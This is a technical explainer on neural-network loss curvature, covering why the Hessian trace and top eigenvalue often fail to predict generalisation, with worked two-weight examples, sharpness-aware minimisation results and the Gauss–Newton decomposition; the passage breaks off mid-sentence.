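# Why the trace and top eigenvalue of the Hessian often fail to predict generalisation in neural networks

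## What the Hessian measures and why flat minima were expected to generalise

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its weights. It describes how the loss curves around the point where training stopped. The full matrix is too large to inspect for any modern network, so researchers usually summarise it by its largest eigenvalue or its trace. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest upward curvature in any direction, and the trace is proportional to the average curvature over random directions. Since the 1990s, many researchers have expected "flat" solutions, where these numbers are small, to do better on new data than "sharp" ones. However, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, note that flatter solutions generalise better in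 some settings and worse in others.

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a prediction. The list of all the weights is w, and its length is d, which can be many billions. A loss function scores each prediction against the correct answer, typically giving zero for a match and a positive number otherwise. The training loss L(w) is the average score over the examples the network trains on, and the test loss is the average over examples it has never seen. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. (Many experiments instead report test error, the share of unseen examples that the network gets wrong.) Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, point out that large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a training loss near zero is no evidence of a small gap. Researchers can compute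 the curvature of the training loss from the training data alone, so if curvature tracked the gap, they could use it to tell good solutions from bad ones without a test set.

### Curvature at a minimum

With one weight, the first derivative of the loss is its slope and the second derivative is its curvature. With d weights there are d slopes, and together they form the gradient g. The Hessian H is a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. For a small step v away from w, Taylor's theorem gives

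L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + gᵀv + ½ vᵀHv.

The term gᵀv multiplies the slope along each weight by the step along that weight and adds up the results. The term vᵀHv accounts for curvature by multiplying the second derivative for each pair of weights by the steps along both weights and adding up the results.

Because H is symmetric, there are d perpendicular directions u that H simply multiplies by a number λ, so Hu = λu. Each u is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along u. The loss bends upwards along u if λ is positive and downwards if λ is negative. The largest eigenvalue is λmax. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. A matrix with no negative eigenvalue is positive semi-definite.

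At a minimum the gradient is zero. No eigenvalue can be negative there either, since a small step along its eigenvector would lower the loss. Only the curvature term of the expansion remains, and it becomes simple once the step is split into components c₁, …, c_d along the eigenvectors:

vᵀHv = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d².

If the step has length ρ, its squared components add up to ρ². The loss rises most when the step lies entirely along the top eigenvector, so the largest rise within radius ρ is ½ρ²λmax. For a step in a random direction, each squared component averages ρ²/d by symmetry, so the average rise over the sphere of radius ρ is ρ²tr(H)/(2d). Wen and colleagues give both formulas as the leading terms for small ρ, with an error of order ρ³.

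These readings assume that the gradient is zero and that no eigenvalue is negative. Where the gradient is not zero, the slope contributes an amount proportional to ρ and the curvature an amount proportional to ρ², so at small radii the slope largely determines the worst rise, whatever the value of λmax. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, show that under the quadratic approximation the worst rise can then be as large as ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λmax, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The slope does not affect the average rise, because its contributions in opposite directions v and −v cancel. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so if none is negative, a small trace means that every eigenvalue is small. If some are negative, upward and downward curvature can cancel in the sum, as the next section discusses.

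Even where both assumptions hold, the trace and λmax can rank solutions differently. For example, a network with 1,000 weights might have one minimum where the Hessian has a single eigenvalue of 10 and the rest are zero, and another where all the eigenvalues are 1. The first is ten times sharper than the second by λmax, but a hundred times flatter by the trace.

### A two-weight example

Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, use a loss small enough to work out by hand:

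L(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂ − 1)².

This is the squared error of a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, fitted to one data point. The input is 1, the network multiplies it by x₁ and then by x₂, and the target is 1. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are 2x₂² and 2x₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 4x₁x₂ − 2.

At the point (1, 1), the loss is zero and all four entries of the Hessian equal 2. Its eigenvalues are 4, along the direction (1, 1), and 0, along (1, −1), so λmax and the trace are both 4. With d = 2, the formulas predict a worst-case rise in loss of 2ρ² and an average rise of ρ².

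For a radius of 0.1 that means 0.02 and 0.01. The exact loss is 0.0214 after a step of that length along (1, 1) and 0.0186 after a step the opposite way, and the exact average around the circle is 0.01001. A step of the same length along (1, −1) raises the loss to only 0.000025, because that direction is tangent to the curve x₁x₂ = 1, where the loss is zero everywhere. All the points on the curve compute the same function but have different Hessians, which matters when the weights are rescaled. Large networks also have continuous sets of minima, in many more dimensions. The theory of Wen and colleagues assumes that these minima form a smooth surface, with zero curvature along the surface and positive curvature perpendicular to it.

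### Estimating the two numbers in large networks

A network with a million weights has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, but its trace and top eigenvalue can be estimated without storing H, using only its products with chosen vectors. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a software library for these estimates, computes the product Hv exactly by differentiating gᵀv with respect to the weights, where g is the gradient of the loss and v is a fixed vector. According to Yao and colleagues, this takes as much computation as one backpropagation, the pass through the network that computes a gradient. *Taming Curvature* (2026) puts it at roughly two.

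Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by repeating this product. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, scales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round stretches the component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue more than the others, until that component dominates. In the two-weight example, one round is enough because H turns (1, 0) into (2, 2), which points along the top eigenvector. Progress is slower in a large network because, as *Taming Curvature* explains, a random starting vector has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the top eigenvector. For d = 1,000,000 weights, the overlap is about 0.001.

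Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, regardless of sign, so it can return a strongly negative eigenvalue instead of λmax. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) therefore uses the Lanczos algorithm, which builds a small matrix from successive Hessian-vector products and estimates the extreme eigenvalues from it. The paper uses 100 iterations and reports that about 500 training examples are enough for a stable estimate. Kaur and colleagues also compute λmax on part of the training set to save computing time. A published λmax may therefore describe the loss on only a sample of the training data.

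Yao and colleagues estimate the trace with Hutchinson's method, which draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computes vᵀHv. In this product, each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by 1, while each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by a random sign and averages to zero, so the mean over many draws is the trace. In the example at (1, 1), the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give 8 and the other two give 0, so the mean is 4. No single draw gives the trace, so the method needs several. Combining random vectors with Lanczos iteration estimates the whole distribution of eigenvalues.

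The Hessian is still hard to measure in large networks. Kalra and colleagues report that iterative solvers can need hundreds of Hessian-vector products and may not converge, and that some fast attention routines in language models lack the second derivatives these products require. They say most existing studies stop at around ten million weights. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) describes a way to measure larger networks, using a version of Lanczos iteration in which each machine stores its own slice of the vectors. Apart from the gradient passes, the machines exchange only a few totals at each step. But much of the evidence on sharpness and generalisation comes from networks that are small by current standards.

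### The case for flat minima

The flat minima hypothesis predicts that sharper solutions have larger generalisation gaps. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the usual intuition that the loss surface on unseen data resembles a randomly perturbed copy of the training surface. Suppose the copy is the training surface shifted sideways by a small vector s. At a training minimum, the gap is then about ½sᵀHs. This is at most ½‖s‖²λmax, which depends on the top eigenvalue, and it averages ‖s‖²tr(H)/(2d) if the shift has a random direction, which depends on the trace. This argument assumes that the shift is about as large at a sharp minimum as at a flat one. That assumption does not follow from the calculus, and much of the dispute over sharpness is about whether it holds.

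The original argument for flat minima was about information. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied the minimum description length principle to neural networks. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) connected the principle to the shape of the error surface, and *Flat Minima* (1997), by the same pair, gave a fuller account. Weights at a flat minimum need less precision than weights at a sharp one, so many of them can be rounded off without harm. The network then takes fewer bits to describe and counts as simpler.

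Along a direction with curvature λ, a weight can move by √(2ε/λ) before the loss rises by ε, so quadrupling the curvature halves the tolerance and adds one bit to the precision required. The total number of bits depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, not on the trace or λmax. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness by the largest box around the weights within which the network's *outputs* stay almost unchanged, rather than by the loss Hessian, and trained networks to enlarge that box. This particular flatness penalty clearly succeeded on a very small task, a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points and a best possible error rate of 9.27 per cent. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that optimum, while ten trained for flatness from the same starting weights ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it.

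Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues brought the idea into modern deep learning in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Practitioners had noticed that networks did worse on test data when each training step averaged the gradient over a large batch of examples. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on image and speech data, from five random starts each, with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss that a short search could find inside a small box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. For a small enough box, this measure is closely related to λmax.

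| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
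| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

In all six cases the large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes training out of narrow basins, so that it settles only in wide ones. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 167 and accuracy fell by 0.22 points, whereas for the shallow network on CIFAR-100 sharpness rose less than ninefold and accuracy fell by more than 3 points. The size of the change in sharpness is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss in accuracy, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty. The experiment also does not separate sharpness from the other effects of batch size. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate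 with Generalization for Deep Neural Networks*, cite several studies arguing that changing the learning rate can compensate for changing the batch size.

Theory offered a firmer footing in the form of PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees about a network whose weights include random noise. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, state one in a form that shows the place of sharpness. Train on m examples to obtain weights w, then add to every weight independent Gaussian noise ν of variance σ². For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

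average test loss at w + ν ≤ L(w) + [average of L(w + ν) − L(w)] + 4√((‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ))/m).

The bracketed term is the average rise in training loss under noise. At a minimum of a smooth loss it is about ½σ²tr(H), by the same reasoning as for the sphere. Flatness helps because it allows a larger σ, which shrinks the last term, without raising the bracketed term much. But the last term also contains ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, and Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that sharpness alone cannot guarantee a small gap and must be considered together with the size of the weights.

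Bounds of this kind can give meaningful guarantees. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) hypothesised that ordinary training succeeds when it lands in a large volume of nearly equally good solutions. They searched for the noise distribution around a trained network that gave the best bound, with a separate noise level for each weight. On a two-class version of the MNIST digits, they guaranteed that the noisy networks had test errors of at most 16 to 22 per cent, depending on the network. Held-out data put an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the same errors. The guarantees are loose, but earlier bounds for networks with more weights than training examples had typically guaranteed nothing.

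If flat solutions generalise better, training should look for them directly. That is the aim of sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced. In place of L(w), SAM sets out to minimise the worst loss within radius ρ of the weights,

max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ,

together with a standard penalty on large weights. Finding the true maximum at every step would cost too much, so the algorithm approximates it. It computes the gradient at w, moves a distance ρ uphill along it, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the original weights. Each update needs two backpropagations, and to keep the comparison fair Foret and colleagues allowed the competing runs twice as many passes through the data. SAM still won in every setting they tried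 on the CIFAR image sets. For one wide residual network on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 16.1 to 12.8 per cent.

Many readers took such results as confirmation that low curvature causes good generalisation. Kaur and colleagues note that, at a minimum of the loss, the ideal SAM objective is L(w) + ½ρ²λmax. But Wen and colleagues showed that directly minimising the loss one step uphill would favour minima whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is small, and proved that SAM's actual update behaves differently when ρ and the learning rate are small. SAM lowers λmax when every step uses the full training set, because the gradient gradually aligns with the top eigenvector, and lowers the trace when every step uses a single example. Practical training uses batch sizes in between, where the alignment behind these results need not hold, so we can't tell from SAM's accuracy gains whether λmax, the trace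 or neither matters for generalisation.

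## What negative eigenvalues do to the trace and the top eigenvalue

The trace and λmax are easy to interpret at a minimum, where the Hessian is positive semi-definite. Training usually stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one, and the network's remaining errors can give the Hessian negative eigenvalues. Tahmasebi and colleagues argue that neither number is then a meaningful measure of sharpness. Similarly, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, treat the trace as a valid indicator and a small λmax as a guarantee of flatness when every eigenvalue is positive.

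### The saddle example

Tahmasebi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a loss of two weights:

L(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁² − x₂²).

Its surface is a saddle, which curves upwards along x₁ and downwards along x₂. The gradient is (x₁, −x₂), so the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. These are its eigenvalues at every point, so the trace is zero everywhere, as it would be if the loss were constant. But a step of length 0.1 from the origin can raise or lower the loss by 0.005.

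The trace still gives the average change in loss correctly. At the origin, each step that raises the loss has a counterpart at right angles that lowers it equally, so the average over a circle is zero. But the average is a poor measure of flatness when rises and falls can cancel. Eigenvalues of 100 and −100 also give a trace of zero, and eigenvalues of 1 and −3 give −2, so judging by the trace would rate that curved surface as flatter than a completely flat one, whose trace is zero.

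λmax avoids this cancellation but leaves out every downward direction. Surfaces with eigenvalues (1, 0), (1, −1) and (1, −100) all have a λmax of 1. If the gradient is zero and the only concern is how far a small step can raise the loss, that is the right answer, because the worst step never points downwards. But λmax alone can't distinguish a minimum from a point where the loss falls away steeply in other directions.

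Where the gradient is not zero, the slope can affect the loss far more than the curvature does. At the point (1, 0) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0). The worst step of length ρ = 0.1 leads to (1.1, 0), where the loss is 0.605. The slope accounts for 0.1 of this 0.105 rise and the curvature for 0.005. The worst rise at the origin is 0.005, so the rise at (1, 0) is 21 times as large even though the two points have identical Hessians.

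Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, study adaptive sharpness, which measures each perturbation relative to the size of the weight it changes. They prove that, for a small radius, the largest rise in loss depends on the top eigenvalue of a suitably scaled Hessian only at points with zero gradient that are not local maxima. Where the gradient is not zero, it dominates. For ordinary sharpness, the formula in the previous section makes the gradient term larger than the curvature term whenever ‖g‖ exceeds ½ρλmax, which is 1 when ρ = 0.05 and λmax = 40.

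This last problem can occur without negative curvature. Both eigenvalues of the bowl ½(x₁² + x₂²) are positive, yet its worst rise at (1, 0) is also 0.105. Like the other two, the problem arises when training stops away from a minimum, but a measure that handles negative eigenvalues correctly may not fix it.

### Whether the example applies to training losses

The saddle function is an odd model of a training loss because it falls without limit along x₂, whereas the usual training losses never go below zero. It also involves no data, so it has no generalisation gap for sharpness to predict. It shows that the trace can be zero on a curved surface, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

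The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues where the training loss is exactly zero, because every such point is a minimum. Negative eigenvalues are therefore a problem only for networks that are still training or that stopped before the loss reached zero.

An actual training loss can have the same kind of saddle. The two-weight network from the previous section has the loss (x₁x₂ − 1)². At the origin, its gradient is zero and its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the trace is 0 and λmax is 2. At every point where the network fits the data perfectly, both the trace and λmax are at least 4. By both measures, the saddle is therefore flatter than every perfect solution, even though the network there outputs zero for every input.

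Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, found the same thing in full-sized image networks. They trained with a squared-error loss on 5,000 images at a time, using gradient descent with the largest steps that still let it converge. With K classes, each bias in the output layer has a curvature of exactly 2/K. The top eigenvalue is at least as large as the curvature along any direction, so λmax cannot fall below 2/K. For the ten digits in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, this lower bound is 0.2.

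In a 34-layer network trained on SVHN, λmax reached the floor within the first 100 iterations, and accuracy was no better than random guessing while it stayed there. The ten largest eigenvalues all equalled 0.2. Galli and colleagues report that the eigenvalues just below the top K at such points were smaller but not negligible, and came in pairs that summed to zero. These pairs cancelled in the trace, which was therefore about 2, the sum of the ten largest eigenvalues. Runs in which λmax stayed slightly above the floor often reached a low training loss and high test accuracy.

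These stuck networks are easy to recognise as bad solutions from their training loss. Researchers normally use sharpness to choose between networks that fit the training data about equally well, and Galli and colleagues warn against comparing points with different training losses. Their result is a good reason to hold the training loss fixed, but it does not show that negative curvature misleads researchers who already do so.

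Negative curvature is harder to spot when it affects only part of the data. In *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 5,000 images and one of the rarest had 83. The Hessian of the overall loss looked like that of a minimum, but the Hessian of the rare class's loss had many negative eigenvalues, even though that loss and its gradient were both small. The overall Hessian averages over examples, so 83 images have little influence on it.

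Training with SAM removed most of this negative curvature, and Rangwani and colleagues report a 20 per cent increase in validation accuracy on the rare class. This does not prove that the negative eigenvalues caused the poor accuracy, because the rare class's loss also had a much larger λmax than the common class's.

It is also doubtful that SAM generally escapes saddles. Rangwani and colleagues analyse a simplified version whose uphill step is ρ times the gradient. On the saddle ½(x₁² − x₂²), this step multiplies the push away from the origin along x₂ by 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 the escape is 10 per cent slower than in ordinary training. Above ρ = 1, the push reverses and pulls the weights back towards the saddle. Standard SAM takes an uphill step of fixed length ρ, so by the same calculation it pulls back any point closer to the origin than ρ.

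*An SDE for Modeling SAM*, by Monzio Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023), proves more generally that saddles can attract SAM, although gradient noise lets it escape after a long time. They also object that the analysis by Rangwani and colleagues relies on results derived for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. SAM may well have helped the rare classes, but the theory does not show that it did so by escaping saddles.

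### The Frobenius norm as a repair

Tahmasebi and colleagues propose replacing the trace with the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues:

‖H‖F = √(λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The Frobenius norm squares the eigenvalues, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. The norm is 0 on a level plain, √2 ≈ 1.41 on the saddle, and about 141 for eigenvalues of 100 and −100. It can be estimated without computing the eigenvalues, because the average squared length of Hz is ‖H‖F² when z is a random vector of independent standard Gaussian entries.

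A drawback of the norm is that it also treats downward curvature as sharpness. A bowl with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has the same norm as the saddle, although the bowl has a minimum and the saddle has a direction that lowers the loss. The flat minima argument gives no reason to penalise a solution as much for downward curvature as for upward curvature.

The norm doesn't solve the other problems either. It is the same at (1, 0) as at the origin of the saddle, so it doesn't reflect the difference in slope between the two points. In the two-weight network, it is √8 ≈ 2.83 at the useless saddle and at least 4 at every perfect solution, so it ranks them in the same wrong order as the trace and λmax.

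The norm is more useful alongside the trace than in place of it. When no eigenvalue is negative, the trace is always at least as large as the Frobenius norm, so a trace below the norm proves that negative eigenvalues exist. The two numbers also limit λmax. Omae and colleagues use a known bound,

λmax ≤ m + √(d − 1) · s,

where m is the mean of the eigenvalues and s is their standard deviation. The trace gives m, and the trace and Frobenius norm together give s. On the saddle, m = 0 and s = 1, so the bound is 1, which is exactly λmax.

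### A general family of measures

The Frobenius norm is one member of a large family that Tahmasebi and colleagues define. To compute a measure in this family, draw steps v from a chosen distribution μ, work out the curvature term ½vᵀHv for each, apply a function ψ to the results, average them, and apply a second function φ to the average:

S = φ(average of ψ(½vᵀHv)).

If the steps are random directions of length one and both functions leave their input unchanged, S is the trace divided by 2d. To get the Frobenius norm, the measure uses Gaussian steps and averages both the curvature term and its square. These averages give the variance of the curvature term, which is half of ‖H‖F². On the saddle, the curvature term has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the squared norm is 2. The trace therefore measures the average change in loss under random steps, and the Frobenius norm measures how much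 that change varies.

The family also includes the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues, which Tahmasebi and colleagues chose because it stays the same when the weights are rescaled. Their formula averages exp(−½vᵀHv) over all possible steps v. If any eigenvalue is negative, this quantity grows without limit along the corresponding eigenvector and the average diverges, so the determinant doesn't solve the problem of negative eigenvalues. In practice, Tahmasebi and colleagues keep the result finite by drawing steps from a small cube around the weights.

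By the universality theorem, the family can represent every continuous function of the Hessian, given enough averages. For a network with two weights, three steps are enough. The steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the diagonal entries of H, and (1, 1) then gives the off-diagonal entry, so φ can compute any continuous function of H from these entries. With d weights this takes up to d(d + 1)/2 averages, or about 500 billion for a network with a million weights. A measure that depends only on the eigenvalues needs at most d averages if the eigenvalues lie in a bounded range.

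The theorem describes what the family can express, but not how to choose a member that predicts generalisation. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice for a given task is often unclear in advance.

They also turn each measure into a training method by replacing ½vᵀHv with the actual change in loss after a small step, [L(w + ρv) − L(w)]/ρ². They prove that for small ρ, minimising the training loss plus ρ² times this measure nearly minimises the measure among zero-loss solutions. However, the guarantee holds only close to those solutions, and the proof assumes that the gradient's norm is below ρ². The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at zero-loss solutions, so the theorem does not cover the negative eigenvalues that motivated the repair.

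### Results on image data

Tahmasebi and colleagues tested three methods from the family: Frob-SAM, Trace-SAM and Det-SAM, which penalise the Frobenius norm, trace and determinant. They trained an 18-layer residual network on three image sets, using the full data, the first 10 per cent of it, or the full data with 20 per cent of the labels deliberately made wrong. The table gives the average test accuracy over four runs, with plain SAM and ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for comparison.

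| Training data | Frob-SAM | Trace-SAM | Det-SAM | SAM | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full | 94.96% | 95.04% | 95.10% | 95.54% | 94.81% |
| CIFAR-100, full | 77.16% | 77.61% | 77.64% | 78.62% | 77.00% |
| SVHN, full | 96.26% | 96.37% | 96.32% | 96.45% | 96.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of data | 74.49% | 74.46% | 74.22% | 72.96% | 74.98% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of data | 38.30% | 37.50% | 37.48% | 36.87% | 37.64% |
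| SVHN, 10% of data | 89.23% | 89.90% | 89.85% | 89.80% | 89.89% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 87.57% | 87.20% | 83.61% | 85.42% | 82.78% |
| CIFAR-100, wrong labels | 65.73% | 65.29% | 64.73% | 66.12% | 64.16% |
| SVHN, wrong labels | 90.11% | 91.01% | 90.56% | 90.66% | 87.78% |

On the full, clean data, plain SAM beat all three new methods on every image set. Its lead over Frob-SAM was 1.46 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and smaller on the other two. SAM scored higher than Frob-SAM in six of the nine settings overall.

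Tahmasebi and colleagues highlight their result on CIFAR10-S, a reduced version of CIFAR-10, where Frob-SAM beat SAM by just over 1.5 points. This is weak evidence for the Frobenius norm. The standard errors were 1.15 points for Frob-SAM and 0.77 for SAM, so the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error. SGD did better than both, and Trace-SAM came within 0.03 points of Frob-SAM. The difference more likely reflects a poor result for SAM than a good one for Frob-SAM.

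The tuning also favoured Frob-SAM. Tahmasebi and colleagues chose its penalty weight from six values and its radius from two, separately for each dataset, but took SAM's radius from earlier work. On CIFAR10-S they chose the smallest of the six weights, the one that makes Frob-SAM most like SGD.

The result on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels is much stronger. Frob-SAM beat SAM by 2.15 points and SGD by 4.79, with standard errors of at most 0.2 points. But Trace-SAM was only 0.37 points behind Frob-SAM, so most of the gain does not depend on removing the signs of the eigenvalues.

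Comparing Frob-SAM with Trace-SAM is the closest these experiments come to testing the cancellation argument. If cancellation were a serious problem in practice, Frob-SAM should regularly outperform Trace-SAM. It did better in four settings and worse in five, including all three with full, clean data.

Even that comparison is not clean, because Frob-SAM does not penalise the Frobenius norm alone. In practice it penalises the variance of the loss under random steps, and the slope adds to that variance. Expanding the loss to second order gives a penalty proportional to

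2‖g‖² + ρ²‖H‖F².

When ρ is 0.01, one of the two radii tried, and the Frobenius norm is 100, the gradient term is larger than the Frobenius-norm term if the gradient's norm exceeds about 0.7. In Trace-SAM the gradient term averages to zero, so Frob-SAM's gains could come partly from penalising the gradient.

The Hessian is the sum of a Gauss–Newton term, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, and a residual term, which can have them. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, left out the residual term instead of removing the signs of the negative eigenvalues. They trained some networks with a penalty on the full trace and others with a penalty on the Gauss–Newton trace alone, and averaged the results over five runs. The full penalty improved accuracy little on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The Gauss–Newton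 penalty did consistently better, with a gain of 1.6 per cent on ImageNet.

This is better evidence than the Frob-SAM results that the residual term makes the trace a poor training target. Cancellation could be the reason, since a network can lower its full trace by making negative eigenvalues more negative, without becoming flatter in the directions where the loss curves upward. Dauphin and colleagues argue instead that the residual term carries information about how the network's features could change, and that penalising it weakens a signal that helps the network learn. Both explanations predict that the Gauss–Newton penalty will do better, so we cannot tell from the accuracy results alone which is right.

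## Where negative eigenvalues come from and how large they are in trained networks

Every negative eigenvalue of the Hessian comes from its residual term, which is proportional to the network's errors on its training data and so shrinks as training reduces them. How much negative curvature distorts the trace and λmax therefore depends on how large the residual term is when training stops.

### Splitting the Hessian

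Let z be the list of outputs that the network computes for one training example, and ℓ(z) the loss on that example. For a classifier, the outputs are the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. A weight affects the loss only through the outputs, so by the chain rule the slope along weight i is

∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂wᵢ).

Both factors in each product can change when weight j moves. The product rule then gives

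∂²ℓ/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ (∂²ℓ/∂zₖ∂zₘ)(∂zₖ/∂wᵢ)(∂zₘ/∂wⱼ) + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)(∂²zₖ/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ).

Averaging over the training examples turns the double sum into the Gauss–Newton term and the single sum into the residual term.

The Gauss–Newton term uses only first derivatives of the outputs. For a small step v in the weights, let a be the first-order change in the outputs. The term adds the average of aᵀH_z a to vᵀHv, where H_z is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, are convex in the outputs, so H_z has no negative eigenvalues. This means aᵀH_z a is never negative, so the Gauss–Newton term has no negative eigenvalues either.

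Kühn and Rosenow (2026) explain this another way in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*. For squared error and cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton term is the Hessian of a different loss that uses the network's current outputs as labels. The network matches those labels perfectly, so it is at a minimum of that loss.

The residual term can have negative eigenvalues because it multiplies the second derivatives of each output by the prediction error, ∂ℓ/∂zₖ, and either factor can be positive or negative. For squared error, ∂ℓ/∂zₖ is 2(output − target), and for cross-entropy it is the predicted probability minus the label. The residual term vanishes when the outputs fit the labels exactly, and Dauphin and colleagues note that many studies and optimisation methods drop it for that reason.

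### Just off the valley

In the two-weight example, the output is x₁x₂ and the loss, (x₁x₂ − 1)², is zero along the valley x₁x₂ = 1. The Gauss–Newton term has diagonal entries 2x₂² and 2x₁² and off-diagonal entries 2x₁x₂. The residual term has zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries 2(x₁x₂ − 1).

When x₁ = x₂, both terms have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their eigenvalues add. The table gives the eigenvalue along (1, 1) first and the one along (1, −1) second.

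| x₁ = x₂ | Output | Loss | Gauss–Newton term | Residual term | Hessian | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| √1.1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 4.4, 0 | 0.2, −0.2 | 4.6, −0.2 | 4.4 |
| √0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.6, 0 | −0.2, 0.2 | 3.4, 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | −2, 2 | −2, 2 | 0 |

The training loss is the same at √1.1 and √0.9, but the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue only at √1.1. A step along (1, −1) adds t to one weight and subtracts t from the other, so the product changes from x₁² to x₁² − t². The output therefore falls for either sign of t. This lowers the loss at √1.1, where the output is too high, and raises it at √0.9, where the output is too low.

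The direction (1, −1) is tangent to the curve x₁x₂ = 1.1, along which the output and therefore the loss are constant. Kühn and Rosenow point out that directions like this, which come from a symmetry of the network, are guaranteed to have zero curvature in the full Hessian only where the gradient is zero. The Gauss–Newton term is zero along them everywhere, so the residual term determines the sign of the curvature.

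The downward curvature also extends only a short distance. Along (1, −1) from (√1.1, √1.1), the exact loss after a step of length s is 0.01 − 0.1s² + 0.25s⁴, which falls to zero at s ≈ 0.447 and then rises. The quadratic approximation keeps only the first two terms, so at the same distance it predicts a loss of −0.01, which is impossible for a squared error.

If the output exceeds the target by a small amount r, the loss is r² and the eigenvalues are 4 + 6r and −2r. Cutting the loss a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore shrinks the negative eigenvalue only tenfold, from −0.2 to −0.02. But its magnitude is then about 0.5 per cent of λmax, which is 4.06. Even at a loss of 0.01, the residual term adds only 0.2 to λmax, and it does not change the trace.

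### Why a plain ReLU network cannot have a negative trace

The residual term does not affect the trace because the output x₁x₂ is linear in each weight when the other is held fixed. Its second derivative with respect to either weight is therefore zero, so the residual term adds nothing to the diagonal entries of the Hessian, which sum to the trace.

The same holds for a much larger class of networks. A ReLU activation passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose that one weight in a ReLU network changes while the rest stay fixed. The input to the neuron it feeds changes in proportion, and every later layer applies only weighted sums and ReLUs. Each output is therefore a chain of straight segments as a function of that weight. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where a neuron switches on or off. Away from the kinks, then,

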